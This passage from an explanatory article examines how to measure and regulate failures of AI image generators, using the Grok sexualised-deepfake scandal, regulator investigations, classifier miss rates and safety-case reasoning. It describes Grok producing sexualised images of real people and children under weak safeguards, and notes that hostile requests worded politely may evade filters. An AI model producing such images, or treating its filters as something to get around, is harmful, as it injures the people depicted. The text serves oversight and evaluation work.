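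The episode also depended on what the company chose to allow. The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon accuse it of advertising a "spicy mode" and using weak safeguards to attract customers. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Oregon's attorney general as saying the company treated the missing safety measures as "a feature, not a bug". No court has ruled on these claims. It is not disputed, though, that X was able to sharply reduce the number of images within a day by restricting access, or that it forbade bikini edits only after two weeks of public protest. If a company's rules permit such edits, a filter that enforces the rules perfectly will let them all through, and a test that scores outputs against those rules will find no failures.

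### The limits of public records

Researchers could estimate a rate for Grok only because its account posted the images publicly. For most services, including Grok's own app and website, outsiders see neither the images nor how many were generated. They learn of individual failures but can't calculate a failure rate from them.

Reports of abuse do not fill this gap. Oregon alleges that xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, but that fewer than 13,500 were usable at first because the rest lacked basic information. Even complete reports would be hard to convert into a rate, because their number rises both when users make more illegal images and when a company improves its detection. Many victims also never find out that an image exists, so they cannot report it.

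Removal also complicates the count. In the Center's sample, 29% of the sexualised images of children were still accessible on 15 January. A researcher who began collecting on that date would have missed most of the others, although some images remained available at their direct addresses after X removed the posts.

Outsiders also cannot tell which version of a system they are testing. In November the company said that it would "keep testing and adjusting those protections", according to Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*. Such adjustments are sensible, but they mean that the February results may not describe the service in December. If a prompt that worked in February fails in December, the company may have fixed the general problem or blocked only the wording that journalists used.

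### Where the investigations stand

Regulators can demand internal records that researchers cannot get. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a case against X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January 2026. The tracker Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, then announced an audit of X and Grok using Ofcom's own accounts and devices. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact, offers search or produces pornography. Ofcom is therefore investigating how the platform handled the images, and its decision may contain little about the generator.

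On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to illegal content. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says Ofcom had found that, under specific conditions, some pornographic material remained accessible to accounts whose users had not proved they were adults. X fixed this immediately. The fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok, and Ofcom has made no finding on the rest of the case. It planned another update before the end of the year.

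The European Commission opened its own case in January under the Digital Services Act and had not reached a decision by early December. In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. The city of Baltimore has taken legal action, and California's attorney general has opened an investigation.

### What the law asks companies to show

Both European cases concern the quality of a company's risk assessment. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create for society. According to the Commission's statement in Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), X also had to send the Commission a special report before it deployed any Grok function with a critical impact on those risks. The Commission could therefore find an infringement simply because X had not done the assessment, without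 measuring how often Grok produced illegal images.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" with its controls "managed". Vergnolle argues that Grok is part of X or closely enough connected to belong in the reports, and that the Commission should stop platforms from leaving out integrated services. The case may settle whether X's narrower reading is lawful.

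The British act requires a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of illegal content, proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and systems that remove it quickly. A benchmark score for the generator would not satisfy either law, because the risk also depends on who uses the service, how far images spread and how long they stay online. But neither law sets a maximum unsafe rate, a required number of tests or a confidence level, so a company can write "low risk" without any measurement that a reader could check.

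An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that a new prohibition will achieve more than firmly enforcing the existing duties would.

Evidence about sexual images of children is especially hard to collect, because generating them is a crime and a developer cannot freely run thousands of test prompts to count failures. Indirect measurements are possible, however. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o, it blocked edits to realistic pictures of children and tested the classifier that recognises them. The classifier identified 97% of 1,113 such pictures, so it missed about 33. One in five of the pictures it labelled as children showed something else, and OpenAI accepted most of these errors in order to be cautious with young-looking adults. The 3% miss rate for this one layer is not the failure rate of the whole system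 or a bound on it, because a system failure also requires someone to make an illegal request and the other filters to fail.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power connect partial measurements like these in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for every step. A reader can see which step lacks support, which a table of scores would not show.

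A service that produces ten million images a day might claim that at most 1,000 of them are unsafe. Suppose its logs show that at most 0.1% of requests are hostile, or 10,000 a day. If the filters let through at most 1.2% of those, the upper bound calculated above for Images 2.0, hostile requests produce up to 120 unsafe images. The other 9.99 million requests can then produce at most 880, or about one in 11,000. Reviewers could support that limit with 95% confidence by checking 34,000 images from ordinary requests and finding none unsafe.

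Each step of the calculation depends on something the operator has to defend. The share of hostile requests comes from a classifier that may miss politely worded ones, as most of the requests to Grok probably were. The 1.2% applies to a fixed set of prompts, so the operator needs separate evidence about adaptive attackers. The operator also needs a rule for what happens when traffic changes. Grok's output rose fourteenfold in nine days, and most of the new requests were of a kind that earlier traffic gave no reason to expect. A safety case for such a service would have to state the level of hostile requests at which the operator restricts the feature, and show that someone is monitoring for it.
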